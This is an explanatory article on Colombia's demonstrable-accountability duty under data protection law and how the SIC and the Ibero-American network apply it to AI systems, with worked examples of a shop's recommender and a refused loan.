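# Nelson Remolina Angarita on demonstrable accountability for AI systems in Colombia

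## Remolina and the Colombian duty to prove compliance

In Colombia, an organization that handles personal data must obey data protection law and be able to prove, when the authority asks, that it took appropriate and effective measures to do so. Colombian lawyers call this duty of proof *responsabilidad demostrada*, or demonstrable accountability. The government wrote it into a 2013 decree that does not mention artificial intelligence. Nelson Remolina Angarita is a law professor who headed data protection from 2018 to 2022 at the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), the agency that enforces the law. He considers the duty one of the rules that AI projects must already follow.

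Remolina is primarily an academic. He had taught at Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá for 17 years when he joined the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), according to a profile by the university. He co-founded the university's research group on internet and e-commerce law in 2001 and set up an observatory on data protection in Colombia in 2008. His 2013 book was a commentary on the country's general data protection statute; Hernández León's *El principio de 'accountability' en la protección de datos personales* (2019) cites it on the commercial value of personal data. He was sworn in as Superintendente Delegado para la Protección de Datos Personales (deputy superintendent for personal data protection) on 23 October 2018, according to the SIC's *Superintendente de Industria y Comercio posesiona a los seis Superintendentes Delegados* (2018). He left on 31 March 2022 and returned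 to the university. He has directed its master's program in law, technology and digital society since January 2025, according to *Nelson Remolina Angarita*, an entry in The Org's online staff directory.

Remolina did not sign the guides and AI project that the SIC issued under its own name during his years in office, or the texts that SIC staff helped to draft and two international networks adopted. His own words on AI come mainly from two sources. One is *Tratamiento de datos personales e inteligencia artificial* (Remolina Angarita, 2022), a set of slides from a talk he gave as deputy superintendent on 28 January 2020. The other is Remolina Angarita's *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana*, a 255-page report on updating the standards of the Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos (RIPD), the network of Ibero-American data protection authorities.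 The Ibero-American General Secretariat posted the report in June 2026, with a note that the opinions are his alone. Its tables of national law cover the law only up to 31 December 2024.

### Habeas data and the two statutes

In Colombia, habeas data is a person's right to know, update and correct the information others have collected about them in databases and files. Article 15 of the Constitution protects it. Opening the event recorded in Universidad Externado de Colombia's *10 años de la ley de protección de datos* (2024), Sandra Ortiz traced the case law to judgment T-414 of 1992, which Justice Ciro Angarita wrote. Remolina named his observatory after the justice.

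Congress has passed two laws on the right. Law 1266 of 2008 covers credit histories and other financial, commercial and service data, and Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1581 de 2012* (2012) is the general statute. The SIC's data protection office supervises public and private bodies under both laws, according to the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Data Protection* page.

Law 1581 defines three roles. The controller (*responsable*) decides about the database or the processing, the processor (*encargado*) handles the data on the controller's behalf, and the data subject (*titular*) is the individual the data are about. If a bank scores loan applicants with software that an outside firm runs for it, the bank is the controller, the firm is the processor, and the applicants are the data subjects.

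### What the decree requires

The government issued the detailed rules on 27 June 2013 in the Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo's *Decreto 1377 de 2013* (2013). Its preamble lists demonstrable accountability among the matters that needed regulating and explains it as *rendición de cuentas*, the rendering of accounts. Since 2015 the same articles have been part of Decree 1074, which compiles the rules for trade and industry. The accountability provisions now begin at article 2.2.2.25.6.1, though lawyers still cite them by their old numbers, 26 and 27.

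Article 26 holds the core of the duty. Controllers must be able to demonstrate, at the SIC's request, that they have put in place appropriate and effective measures to meet their obligations under Law 1581 and the decree. How much they must do depends on four things:

- the controller's legal nature and, where relevant, its size as a business
- the nature of the data
- the type of processing
- the risks that the processing could create for data subjects' rights

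A corner shop with a list of delivery addresses therefore has to prove far less to the SIC than a hospital with a database of diagnoses. But a small business can also process sensitive data in risky ways, as a five-person start-up that analyzes faces does. The decree has no formula for weighing one factor against another.

Under Article 27, the organization's internal policies must ensure an administrative structure proportionate to the business, practical mechanisms such as staff training, and a process for answering data subjects' questions and complaints.

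Other articles of the decree set out the kinds of evidence a controller needs. It must keep proof of each data subject's consent (article 8). When the SIC asks, it must describe how it collects, stores, uses, circulates and deletes data, and explain why it needed the data in each case (article 4). Both controllers and processors must document their procedures for processing, keeping and deleting data (article 11).

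The controller must prove compliance to the SIC. Data subjects can ask what a company holds about them and can complain, but article 26 does not entitle them to see the compliance file. The duty's force therefore depends on the SIC's readiness to ask for proof.

Proof of compliance also matters when the SIC considers a sanction. The last paragraph of article 27, which the SIC quotes in its 2021 AI project, requires the agency to take a controller's specific measures and policies into account. Under Law 1581, private bodies face fines of up to 2,000 monthly minimum wages and, in serious cases, closure of the operation. The paragraph doesn't set a fixed reduction or grant immunity, but a company that leaks customer records may receive a lighter sanction if it can show the SIC its risk assessments and training logs. If it has no evidence of compliance to show, it has also broken article 26.

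Law 2157 of 2021 later extended demonstrable accountability to credit data by adding article 19A to Law 1266. The sources, operators and users of financial and credit information must now also be able to demonstrate appropriate and effective measures. Their duty is set by statute, but for personal data in general the duty still rests on a decree, which a government could amend without going to Congress. This weakens any argument for using the duty to govern AI, though no government has so far used that power to withdraw it.

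In 2015 the SIC published a guide to putting the principle into practice. It advises organizations to run a standing program for managing personal data, with senior management backing, a person in charge, an inventory of databases, written procedures, training and regular review. It also advises them to have a system to identify, measure, control and monitor whatever could lead them to break data protection rules, in a passage that recurs in the agency's later AI work. Remolina was a university professor in 2015 and was appointed three years later. He credits the guide to the SIC in his slides, and there is no evidence that he was involved in it.

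### The argument for applying it to AI

The argument for extending the duty to AI is that data protection law applies regardless of the technology used. It therefore covers AI systems that process personal data, and those who build or use such systems must be able to prove that they comply.

Remolina sets out the first steps of the argument in the 2026 report. He calls technologies "a tool to collect, use, circulate or, in general, process personal data" and concludes that anyone who uses them must respect the rules on processing. He is writing about the whole region, and about neurotechnology and connected devices as well as AI, so he is stating a general principle rather than interpreting Colombian law in particular.

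The text of the Colombian law supports him. Law 1581 defines processing as any operation or set of operations on personal data, such as collection, storage, use, circulation or deletion, and doesn't specify a tool. Article 2, reproduced in DMS Jurídica's *Ley 1581 de 2012* (2020), extends the law to personal data in any database that public or private bodies can process. Training a model on customer records is a use of those records, so the law covers it unless an exception applies. The exceptions, such as the one for databases that people keep for purely personal or domestic purposes, depend on who holds the data and why.

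The law's neutral wording covers AI, but it also subjects AI to rules that lawmakers wrote for databases of information collected with consent. Under article 5 of the decree, a controller that changes the purpose of its processing must get new authorization from data subjects. A retailer that collected addresses to deliver parcels would need new authorization before using them to train a model that predicts purchases, unless its customers had already agreed to that purpose.

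Proving compliance is harder for data from the open web. Under Article 5, anyone may process personal data from publicly accessible sources only if the data are public by nature, and the decree's examples are marital status, profession, and status as a merchant or public servant. A developer that copies family photographs from open social media profiles could hardly rely on that provision. If the law applies as written, developers may be unable to prove that some common ways of building AI are lawful. Remolina holds that existing law already binds AI developers and that it needs updating. He devotes a chapter of the 2026 report to the need to modernize data protection rules, and he proposes additions on AI to the RIPD's standards.

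The law applies to AI that processes personal data, so its reach depends on what counts as personal. The statute defines personal data broadly, as any information linked to, or capable of being associated with, an identified or identifiable person. This includes the records used in training, the details a user types into a chatbot, and much of what AI systems produce. A score that ranks a named applicant as a bad credit risk is information about that applicant, even though no one collected it from them. A system that forecasts river levels from rain gauges falls outside the law because it doesn't process personal data.

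It is less clear whether the developer must account for the trained model itself as personal data. Law 1581 defines a database as an organized set of personal data, and a neural network's numerical weights do not look like one, although a network can sometimes reproduce records from its training data. Even if the weights are not a database, the developer must still account for the training data and for what the system does with people's information when it is used.

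Law 1581 applies to processing carried out in Colombian territory, and to foreign controllers and processors when Colombian law applies to them under international rules and treaties. A developer that trains a model abroad on data gathered abroad can dispute that it has any obligations to the SIC. The Colombian hospital or bank that uses the model cannot make that argument about the patient or client data it enters.

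The argument is most overbroad in its conclusion, which refers to "makers and users of AI", a looser category than the controllers on whom Article 26 places the duty. In the loan example, the bank must prove compliance because it decided to score its applicants. The outside firm, as a processor, must give the SIC evidence of its security measures and document its procedures, but it does not bear the full duty. If the firm keeps the applicants' data to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use because it is then deciding about the processing. A programmer who writes the scoring software and never touches an applicant's data is neither controller nor processor. A defensible conclusion is that developers and deployers must prove compliance to the extent that they decide about personal data.

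The SIC can use article 26 to ask a bank to show that it scores applicants in line with data protection law, but not to ask for proof that the system is safe or good for society. The two kinds of proof overlap, because the eight principles of Law 1581, which Remolina set out in his slides, include truthfulness or quality of data, transparency and security. A lender that judges people on false or outdated records therefore has a data protection problem, but a bad business idea may not create one if the records are accurate and the consents are valid.

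The best evidence of what Remolina himself asserts is the slides from a talk he gave on personal data and AI. In them he described a duty to adopt measures that are appropriate, effective, useful, timely and demonstrable, and to keep them under permanent review, and he cited articles 26 and 27 as its source. He added the words "useful" and "timely"; article 26 mentions appropriate and effective measures. The additions are sensible because they make it hard to defend a risk assessment written after a system's launch or a policy that nobody consults, though a strict reading of "effective" might also rule these out. The next slides cover risk management, privacy impact studies (assessments of a project's data processing made before it starts), and privacy, ethics and security by design and by default.

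The 2026 report is weaker support because Remolina Angarita never names *responsabilidad demostrada* in its pages on AI, which cover biased data, faulty algorithms, transparency, explanations and the EU's AI Act. The report does touch on the idea. When he discusses a 2023 judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, he insists that states must guarantee data rights in practice, and the report has an annex of good practices, where he lists tools that help organizations demonstrate compliance. But the direct link he draws under his own name between the Colombian duty and AI dates from January 2020.

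### How the SIC carried the duty to AI

The SIC began working on AI and personal data on 18 March 2019, five months after Remolina took office. His slides show the same date, followed by a survey question about the priority respondents would give a list of recommendations for creators of AI systems.

In June of that year the RIPD approved its general recommendations for data processing in AI. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto* (2021) says the agency led and contributed to the drafting of AI documents abroad, and cites these recommendations as an example. The ten recommendations are addressed to developers and include demonstrable accountability, compliance with local data protection law, and privacy impact studies. The network cannot bind a company in Bogotá, but its text shows that authorities across the region shared the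 SIC's approach, which is useful to a regulator whose own statute does not mention AI.

The Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide forum of data protection authorities, followed in October 2020 with a resolution on accountability in the development and use of AI. The SIC reports that it took part in drafting and promoting this one as well. The assembly urged organizations to consider several measures, among them:

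- assessing the possible impact on human rights before they develop or use an AI system
- testing its reliability and accuracy, and looking for bias, before they put it to use
- adopting accountability measures that match the risk of interference with human rights

Testing for accuracy and bias goes beyond what a controller would ordinarily file as proof of data protection compliance, and human rights are a wider standard than Law 1581. Article 26 requires Colombian controllers to be able to prove their measures, whereas the assembly only asked organizations to consider them, so its resolution is not a source of duties in Colombia.

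The SIC's most practical step was the sandbox, a supervised space for temporary experiments. The agency published a first draft of the terms on 4 November 2020 and received 17 submissions containing 77 comments on the draft from citizens, authorities, trade associations and companies. It answered them in February 2021 and issued the final terms in April.

The SIC would accept only AI projects in e-commerce, advertising or marketing that involved personal data but were still at the design stage and had not yet processed any. Work was to begin in July 2021 and last at least twelve months. Participants would get free, non-binding advice from the agency on building in privacy from the start, impact studies and demonstrable accountability. The design stage suits the duty to prove compliance because a team can still change what data it will collect, whereas a year after launch it can mostly just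 document what it has already done.

The SIC stated that participating companies remained fully subject to data protection law during the project and afterwards, whereas regulators elsewhere sometimes relax rules inside a sandbox. It offered companies a smaller benefit, an assessment of whether they met the standard of demonstrable accountability, with a view to possible investigations and sanctions. The agency expressly tied this offer to the last paragraph of article 27. A company could thus leave the sandbox with evidence that the SIC had already examined.

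In the same document, the SIC acknowledged that privacy by design and by default does not appear in Law 1581. The agency treats it as a proactive way of meeting the duty of accountability. An AI developer that skips it therefore doesn't violate the statute by doing so, but loses one of the better means of proving that it followed the rules the statute does contain.

The sandbox is good evidence of how the SIC interpreted the law while Remolina ran its data protection office, though the document credits the agency, with input from a presidential advisory office, and does not name him as an author. It does not show that the method works, because the April 2021 terms were written before any selection and so name no participants and report no results. The SIC had also reserved the right to choose none of the proposals. It moved from advising on AI to issuing instructions with External Circular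 002 of 21 August 2024, more than two years after Remolina had left.

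## What AI developers and deployers must be able to prove

The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Lineamientos sobre el Tratamiento de Datos personales en Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, an external circular with ten instructions, gives the fullest list of what an AI project in Colombia must be able to prove. Grenfieth Sierra and Alejandro Londoño drafted the circular, and Superintendent Cielo Rusinque signed it on 21 August 2024.

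The circular applies to controllers, processors, and those who supply, run or consult credit databases. Article 26 of the decree places the duty of proof only on controllers. The SIC covers the others by relying on its power to instruct controllers and processors on how to make their operations comply with Law 1581. It also quotes the Constitutional Court's judgment T-323 of 2024, which held that any AI system must comply with the two data protection statutes.

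The contents of the impact study, the risk management system and the list of security failures to prevent in the 2024 circular appear in nearly the same words in the SIC's sandbox terms of April 2021, from Remolina's time in office. The circular turned these suggestions into instructions to everyone the agency supervises. Its definition of accountability also includes the words "useful" and "timely", which Remolina used in his 2020 slides, but this is weak evidence of his influence because the SIC had also used them in its decisions.

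### Before design

An organization that plans to process personal data with AI must first weigh the project against four criteria:

- Suitability: the processing can achieve its aim.
- Necessity: no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well.
- Reasonableness: the processing serves constitutional purposes.
- Strict proportionality: the harm to people's data rights does not outweigh the benefits.

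If a gym wants to admit members by facial recognition, the system is suitable because it would probably keep non-members out. It would fail on necessity if a membership card worked as well, because a card needs no biometric data. If members often lend their cards to friends, the gym can argue that a card is less effective. The decision then depends on strict proportionality, for which the SIC offers no scale. The circular does not expressly require a written record of the balancing, but a controller without one would have little evidence to present under article 26.

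If the product is likely to pose a high risk to data subjects, the organization must also carry out and document a privacy impact study before design and development begin. The study must contain at least:

- a detailed description of the processing
- an assessment of the specific risks to data subjects' rights and freedoms, which identifies and classifies them
- the measures planned to prevent those risks, including security and software design, with regard for data subjects and anyone else the system could affect

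In the sandbox terms, the SIC had suggested a study with the same contents but without the high-risk condition. The circular is stricter on high-risk projects, which now must have a study, and more lenient on the rest. It doesn't define high risk, so a company that skips the study has to defend its own judgment that the risk was low, ideally with a note dated before the work began.

The instruction on uncertain harm has no counterpart in the sandbox terms. When an organization does not know what harm its processing could cause, it must abstain or take precautions to avoid serious and irreversible damage. But the organization may choose either option, and the SIC does not specify how strong the precautions must be, so a developer determined to proceed will take some precautions and do so.

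### During training

A developer that trains a model on personal data needs a legal basis, usually the data subject's prior, express and informed authorization. The SIC warns that the same requirement applies to private, semi-private or sensitive data found online, in line with the decree's narrow rule on public data.

The warning comes almost word for word from an order against LinkedIn, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC)'s *Resolución Número 71406 de 2023* (2023). Carlos Enrique Salazar Muñoz, then the agency's director of data protection investigations, signed it. Outsiders had scraped LinkedIn, copying profiles in bulk with automated tools, and press reports put the number of affected users at about 500 million. The order concerned LinkedIn's defenses against scrapers, not AI training. Another SIC decision, *RES 58834 2023* (2023), requires a controller or processor that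 scrapes personal data to comply with data protection law. A developer that uses web data would therefore need a record of where it got the data, what kinds of data they include and why it was entitled to use them.

Data quality is harder to prove. The data must be truthful, complete, accurate, up to date, verifiable and understandable, and the SIC points out that the law prohibits processing partial, incomplete, fragmented or misleading data. Taken literally, these requirements would rule out most training sets, because most have missing fields and old entries. They would be workable if they meant that data must be complete and accurate enough for their purpose, though the circular doesn't include that qualification. A developer could then show its checks for gaps, duplicates and errors.

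The SIC is inconsistent about privacy by design. In the circular's introduction, it says developers must apply mathematical techniques that prevent anyone from identifying the people behind the training data. In the instructions, it only recommends differential privacy as one way to build in privacy, and quotes an explanation by Valérie Gauthier, a mathematician at Universidad de los Andes. Differential privacy lets analysts learn about a group without learning about any individual in it, typically by adding random noise either to each person's data or to the answers a trusted data holder gives. A "privacy budget" limits how much the results can reveal, and stronger protection makes them less precise.

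Adding noise to each person's data is in tension with the rule on accuracy, because it deliberately makes every record inexact. A developer could reconcile the two by using the noisy records only to learn general patterns, never to make decisions about the people in them.

### In operation

An organization that runs an AI system must have a risk management system that identifies, measures, controls and monitors risks, which the SIC's 2015 guide only advised. In a footnote, the SIC lists risks that come with algorithms: human bias, technical failures, security vulnerabilities and faulty implementation. Efforts to reduce them must be proportionate to the severity of the possible harm. Monitoring is particularly important for AI because a model can become less accurate after launch as its users change, so a risk register that nobody has updated since then is weak evidence that the organization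 is managing its risks.

The organization must also prevent unauthorized access to personal data and the manipulation, destruction, misuse or disclosure of that data. The sandbox terms listed the same risks and advised companies to keep reviewing their security. The circular adds that the authorities must be able to audit the security measures. Access logs and security test results meet that requirement, but a supplier's assurance alone does not.

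Data subjects have the right to obtain information about the processing of their data at any time and without restrictions. The organization needs "relevant, efficient and demonstrable" strategies for honoring this right and their other statutory rights. It needs a record of requests, with dates and outcomes, to show that its channel for requests works, because an email address in a privacy policy shows only that the channel exists.

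### Who proves what when a company buys its AI

Many companies buy AI from someone else, so no single firm holds all the evidence. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Circular Externa No. 002 de 2025*, which Rusinque signed on 7 October 2025, addresses such cases. It covers any technology transfer, including transfers of software and models, if the product comes with personal data or can be used to process them.

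The provider and the recipient must both:

- identify the functions that process personal data
- check that the technology complies with data protection law
- identify, measure and control the risks
- document their decisions as evidence of compliance
- take corrective action before the final rollout

The circular does not divide these tasks between developers and deployers. According to the table of comments and replies from the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), Sura, an insurance group, asked the agency to define each party's duties or confirm that the duties were shared. The SIC did not accept the request. In reply to another comment, it said that the parties must comply as controllers or processors, according to their roles.

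A developer that trains a model on personal data must prove how it obtained and prepared that data. A deployer must prove why it uses the system, whose data it processes and with what authorization, and how it handles complaints. Deployers often can't assess the risks without information from the developer, such as accuracy test results. The SIC recommends contract clauses on security, audits and each party's responsibilities. These clauses are optional, but without them a deployer may be unable to get the evidence it needs.

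Fasecolda, the federation of Colombian insurers, asked whether a developer that never handles personal data needs a risk management system. The SIC replied by citing article 26, which applies to controllers, and so left the question open.

### The dispute over the SIC's powers

The digital industry chamber of ANDI, a Colombian business association, objected on 21 August 2025 that parts of the draft technology transfer circular exceeded the SIC's powers. Article 21 of Law 1581 allows the SIC to instruct controllers and processors on how to comply with the law. The chamber argued that the SIC may clarify existing duties but not create new ones, such as compulsory due diligence before any transfer, risk management, privacy by design and specified contract clauses.

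The SIC answered that it was only reminding companies of rules that already applied, and that risk management had been compulsory since 2013 under article 26. It still renamed "due diligence" as "verification" and made the contract clauses a recommendation. It also said it had deleted the verbs *suponer* (involve) and *permitir* (allow), which the chamber thought extended the draft to products that could process personal data but might never do so. However, the final circular still covers technologies that "allow" processing. Of the 47 comments from all participants, the SIC accepted seven in full and nine in part.

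The SIC has the better argument on risk, because Article 26 requires measures proportionate to the risk, and a controller cannot meet that standard without assessing the risk. The article does not prescribe a particular system, though; the details come from the SIC's 2015 guide. The chamber is right about privacy by design, as the SIC's own sandbox terms confirm. The final circular describes privacy by design as one of many ways to meet the duty of accountability.

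The same objection could also be raised against the 2024 AI circular, because it rests on the same power. The SIC's footnotes cite an article of Law 1581 for each of the instructions on data quality, information and security, but not for the instruction to abstain or take precautions. If the SIC sanctioned a company for ignoring that instruction, the company would have a good argument that the agency had invented the duty.

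### What the SIC demanded of Facebook

The SIC's best-documented demand for proof during Remolina's years in office is its order against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which an outside app developer passed users' data to a political consultancy. The agency's investigations directorate issued the order on 24 January 2019. Facebook Inc. appealed, and the deputy superintendent for data protection upheld the order in full on 1 April 2020 in the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Resolución Número 12192 de 2020*. The public version gives the official's title but no name, so attributing the decision to Remolina relies on his having held that post at the time.

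The case was about a social network's security rather than AI, but the SIC based its demand for proof on article 26, which also applies to controllers that use AI. It required, among other things:

- a written security program, with periodic tests of its effectiveness
- written privacy impact studies, available to the SIC on request
- an independent audit within four months and then every year for five years
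- a certificate from an independent specialist firm that the measures were in place and working well enough

Facebook could choose the certifying firm, provided that the firm had no conflict of interest.

Facebook Inc. argued that the SIC had not shown its existing security to be inadequate. The deputy superintendent replied that the company had to prove that its measures were appropriate and effective. He considered it unnecessary to establish with certainty whether they were sufficient, because the order was meant to make Facebook demonstrate that. The same approach would help the SIC with AI. If the agency had to prove a flaw in a company's model, it would first need access to the model, but if the company has the burden of proof, the agency can ask it for test results. The Facebook order was preventive, however, and the resolution distinguishes it from a sanction.

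The appeal also depended on where Colombian law applies. Facebook Inc. is based in California, but the deputy superintendent held that it was processing data in Colombia because it collected the data through cookies on devices there. On that reasoning, a foreign chatbot provider that collects data this way would be subject to Law 1581, wherever it trained its model.

A local subsidiary may share the responsibility. In a separate decision on Facebook Colombia's appeal, the SIC held the subsidiary jointly responsible, partly because its advertising business depended on users' data, and gave it until 14 June 2020 to comply (Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, *Superindustria ratifica que Facebook Colombia debe fortalecer medidas de seguridad*, 2020).

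### An invented example: a shop's recommendation system

Suppose that an online shop selling household goods rents a recommendation system from a software firm. The system uses each customer's purchases and clicks to choose which products to display. The shop is the controller and the software firm is its processor. When an SIC inspector asks for proof of compliance, the shop produces these documents:

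| Stage | Document | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before design | Balancing note | Why total sales figures would not work as well as individual purchase histories |
| Before design | Risk note | Why a high risk is unlikely and the shop did no impact study |
| Training | Authorization records | When each customer agreed to personalized recommendations, and in what words |
| Training | Data inventory | Where the data came from and how the shop checked them for errors |
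| Operation | Risk register | Which problems the shop found each month and who fixed them |
| Operation | Contract and security tests | What the software firm may do with the data and how well it protects them |
| Operation | Request log | How the shop handled each request for access, correction or deletion |

The risk note is easy to defend for a shop that sells saucepans. If it also sold medicines, purchases could reveal customers' illnesses, and the shop would probably need a full privacy impact study.

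The inspector then checks the request log entry for a customer who asked the shop to delete her data in March. The shop closed her account and marked the request as complete, but the software firm still has her purchase history and trains the model on it. The shop fails on this point despite its written procedure and complete log, because it did not delete the data. The SIC required Facebook to prevent a similar failure by ensuring that business partners returned or deleted personal data once they had finished using it.

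### Paperwork and results

One objection to accountability is that it rewards companies for good records rather than good results. Colombian law gives this objection some support, because the SIC must take a company's policies and measures into account when considering a sanction, and policies take little effort to write. In the Facebook case, the agency relied on a certificate from a firm that Facebook would choose.

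In the SIC's 2020 decision on Facebook's appeal, the deputy superintendent wrote that accountability goes far beyond issuing documents and drafting policies, and called for "less rhetoric and more action". He defined appropriate measures as those that fit the needs of the processing, and effective measures as those that achieve the desired result. He added that measures must be verifiable, a word missing from article 26 but included in the later article 19A on credit data. By this standard, the shop's deletion procedure is not effective, and the shop cannot use it as a defense.

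The standard works well when an inspector can test the result, such as whether the software firm still has the customer's purchase history. It works less well for accuracy and bias, because the 2024 AI circular sets no error rate and prescribes no test. A lender could choose a measure that makes its credit model look good, meet it every month and document it perfectly. In the LinkedIn order, the SIC required permanent monitoring of whether security measures worked in practice. To get the same assurance about a credit model, the SIC would have to specify what the lender must measure, such as how often the model rejects people who would have repaid.

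## Automated decisions, explanations and human review

Law 1581 gives people no right to refuse a fully automated decision. The rights it gives data subjects concern only their data. They can see, update, correct and in some cases delete it, ask for proof that they authorized the processing, find out how a controller has used the data, and complain to the SIC.

Other countries in the region go further. By Remolina Angarita's count, the general data protection laws of 59% of 22 Ibero-American countries included a right against automated individual decisions at the end of 2024. In *Principios de transparencia y explicabilidad en el tratamiento de datos personales*, Brian Nougrères (2023), the UN special rapporteur on the right to privacy, describes two such laws. In Ecuador, people can demand a reasoned explanation of a decision based wholly or partly on automated assessment, and can challenge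 it. In Uruguay, they can ask which criteria and program the controller used.

Colombians can do part of this with their existing rights. If a landlord's screening software rejects a tenant because it has confused her with a debtor of the same name, she can ask to see her data and have the mistake corrected. If her data are accurate but the software weighs them badly, she has nothing to correct. She can still complain to the SIC, but the agency decides whether to ask the landlord's company for proof under article 26.

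Credit is an exception. Brian Nougrères notes that Law 2157 of 2021 requires a lender that refuses an application to state "the objective reasons" in writing if the applicant asks. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

### The SIC's rules for financial technology

The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC) added a duty to explain in its *Circular Externa No. 001 de 2025*, which Rusinque signed on 18 September 2025, more than three years after Remolina left the SIC. The circular covers firms under the SIC's supervision that use digital technology to offer loans, low-value deposits and similar services. Anyone who receives an unfavorable automated decision from such a firm has a right to a clear explanation. At a minimum, the firm must describe the system's general logic, its main criteria and the factors that most often influence the result.

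A firm may describe the factors in general terms or in groups if the nature of the system or a trade secret prevents a detailed account, as long as the person can still understand the main elements behind the decision. This makes the duty to explain easier to meet, but the firms with the most complicated models might explain the least.

The circular does not require human review. It also excludes lenders that the Superintendencia Financiera, the financial regulator, supervises under the credit data law. An online lender must therefore follow the SIC's instruction, but a bank that scores applicants in the same way need not. The bank must still give applicants objective reasons under Law 2157.

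The SIC derives the right to an explanation from the principle of transparency. In Law 1581, that principle guarantees people only information about the existence of data concerning them, not the logic of a decision. A company could therefore argue that the agency has created a new duty, as ANDI's digital chamber did about technology transfers. The argument would be weak for a refused loan, because Congress has already required reasons there, but stronger for a case such as a blocked digital wallet.

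### Why people need the reasons

In the 2026 report, Remolina Angarita describes three problems with AI that processes personal data. The input data may be partial, insufficient or out of date. The algorithm may have technical faults or biases in its programming, or may run in conditions its designers did not foresee. The system may also be opaque, so nobody outside it can find out why it treated a person as it did.

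Opacity hides the other two problems, although an opaque system can still make accurate decisions. A rejected applicant who knows only the result cannot tell whether to correct a record or dispute the method. Remolina therefore wants people to learn the specific reasons for a decision so they can exercise their rights to due process and a defense. Brian Nougrères adds that people can use this information as evidence to challenge an inaccurate or unfair decision.

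Most of Remolina's general discussion of AI summarizes or quotes her report, including its conclusions and recommendations. She quotes her description of data and algorithm errors from a 2019 study by Alejandro Useche and Jeimy Cano of robo-advisers, programs that give automated investment advice. The classification is sensible, but neither she nor Remolina adds evidence of how often each kind of error occurs.

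Brian Nougrères also drew on Remolina, quoting a 2023 essay in which he wrote that a controller should disclose the logic or method behind a decision as well as the data. That essay is better evidence of his own position than the passages he later took from her.

### What the 2019 guidelines ask of AI projects

The RIPD's *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos* (2019) contains more practical advice. The network's member authorities approved it on 21 June 2019, while Remolina was in office. They ask those who use AI to make decisions about people to:

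- tell them that the process is automated and how it may affect them
- explain the variables and their weight, where possible
- let them check their profile and the sources behind it
- offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision
- monitor the model for bias and produce reports and statistics
- document an impact assessment that the authority can inspect

The authorities ask for a plain-language explanation of the basics of how the algorithm works and how it weighs and correlates data, but not a complete explanation. This limit is reasonable because few loan applicants could use the code itself. The guidelines are not binding, but a Colombian controller that followed them would have useful evidence to show the SIC under article 26.

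### Remolina's proposals and the standards of 2026

The RIPD's 2017 standards already included a right not to be subject to significant decisions based only on automated processing. In the 2026 report, Remolina Angarita proposed four changes related to AI: stricter rules on data quality, an article on transparency in automated decisions, a right of explainability, and bans, taken from the EU's AI Act, on certain practices. He also rewrote the article on accountability and proposed precaution and prevention as new principles.

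The network approved new standards in Cartagena on 26 May 2026, the RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026). They compare with his proposals as follows:

| Remolina's proposal | What the RIPD approved |
|---|---|
| Data must be truthful, verifiable and relevant, and never partial or misleading | Changed: reasonable measures for data quality throughout an AI system's life, and periodic checks of its results (article 19) |
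| People must learn that AI is in use, its logic, the data it uses and whether a qualified human supervises it | Mostly adopted: the system's role, degree of automation, main variables and limitations (article 16) |
| A separate right to an accurate explanation specific to the person's case, and a responsible human to contact | Changed: explanation and human intervention within the right on automated decisions (article 29) |
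| A list of banned practices in article 29 | Left out of that article, which still prohibits discriminatory automated processing |
| "Useful, relevant, effective and timely" mechanisms to prove compliance | Changed: measures proportional to the risk (article 20) |
| Precaution and prevention as principles | Left out of the list of principles (article 11) |

The resemblances do not prove that the network took its wording from him. The network approved the standards before the Ibero-American General Secretariat posted his report in June, and both texts draw on earlier international documents.

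The network went further on automated decisions than he had asked. Article 29 now covers decisions that rest "exclusively or essentially" on automated processing. The 2017 version covered only decisions made without human intervention, so a company could avoid it by having an employee approve every score without reading the file. The new article also requires "meaningful and effective" intervention by a qualified person who can understand the system's main grounds, critically assess its results and depart from them, giving reasons.

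The RIPD's article 29 gives people a narrower right to an explanation than Remolina's version. They can demand an explanation and human intervention when the automated decision is necessary for a contract or they have consented to it. The article does not extend those safeguards to decisions that national law authorizes, such as a welfare agency's automated checks. Remolina's version would have covered any decision that affects the person.

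Accountability also became narrower in one respect. Article 20 requires measures "proportional to the risk" to demonstrate compliance. Remolina's draft had kept the controller's duty to account to data subjects as well as to the authority. The approved article drops the duty to data subjects, though the measures a controller may adopt include procedures for answering their questions and complaints. This brings it closer to Colombia's article 26, under which controllers answer only to the SIC. However, certificates now count as proof only if an authority recognizes them, the recognition rests on independent supervision, and the public can verify them, so a certificate from a firm the company chose itself would not be enough.

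None of this binds companies, because Article 1 describes the standards as guidance for legislators and other policymakers. Colombians will gain the new right only if Congress enacts it. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC) can still give some weight to the network's work. In its fintech circular, it accepts the use of the RIPD's model contract clauses for international data transfers as an appropriate and effective accountability measure.

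### Judges and human review

The Constitutional Court considered human control of AI in judgment T-323 of 2024. An appeal judge in Cartagena had consulted ChatGPT while writing a ruling on health care costs for a child with autism. The Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had used the chatbot after reaching his decision and had not let it replace his reasoning. It held that judges may use AI to support human judgment but not to replace it, and must disclose its use and check its answers. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance.

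The ruling concerns courts, which have a constitutional duty to give reasons, and does not entitle a loan applicant to human review. But it gives a useful test of whether a review is real. The reviewer must reach a conclusion he or she can defend without citing the machine's answer.

### An invented example: a refused loan

Suppose that Marta, a self-employed hairdresser in Cali, applies for a loan through an app. The SIC supervises the lender, which rents its scoring model from a software firm. Marta gets 540 points, the lender requires 600, and the app refuses her within seconds. The lender then has to account for the decision from beginning to end:

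1. Input data: the lender took Marta's income from her bank statements and her payment history from a credit bureau, to which a phone company had reported an unpaid bill. It keeps her authorization and a copy of the data that the model received, with sources and dates.
2. Score: the lender records the score, the cutoff and the version of the model, so that it can run the application again.
3. Reasons: Marta asks why it refused her. The lender replies that the unpaid bill cost her 45 points and her irregular deposits cost 30. It keeps the letter and the calculation behind it.
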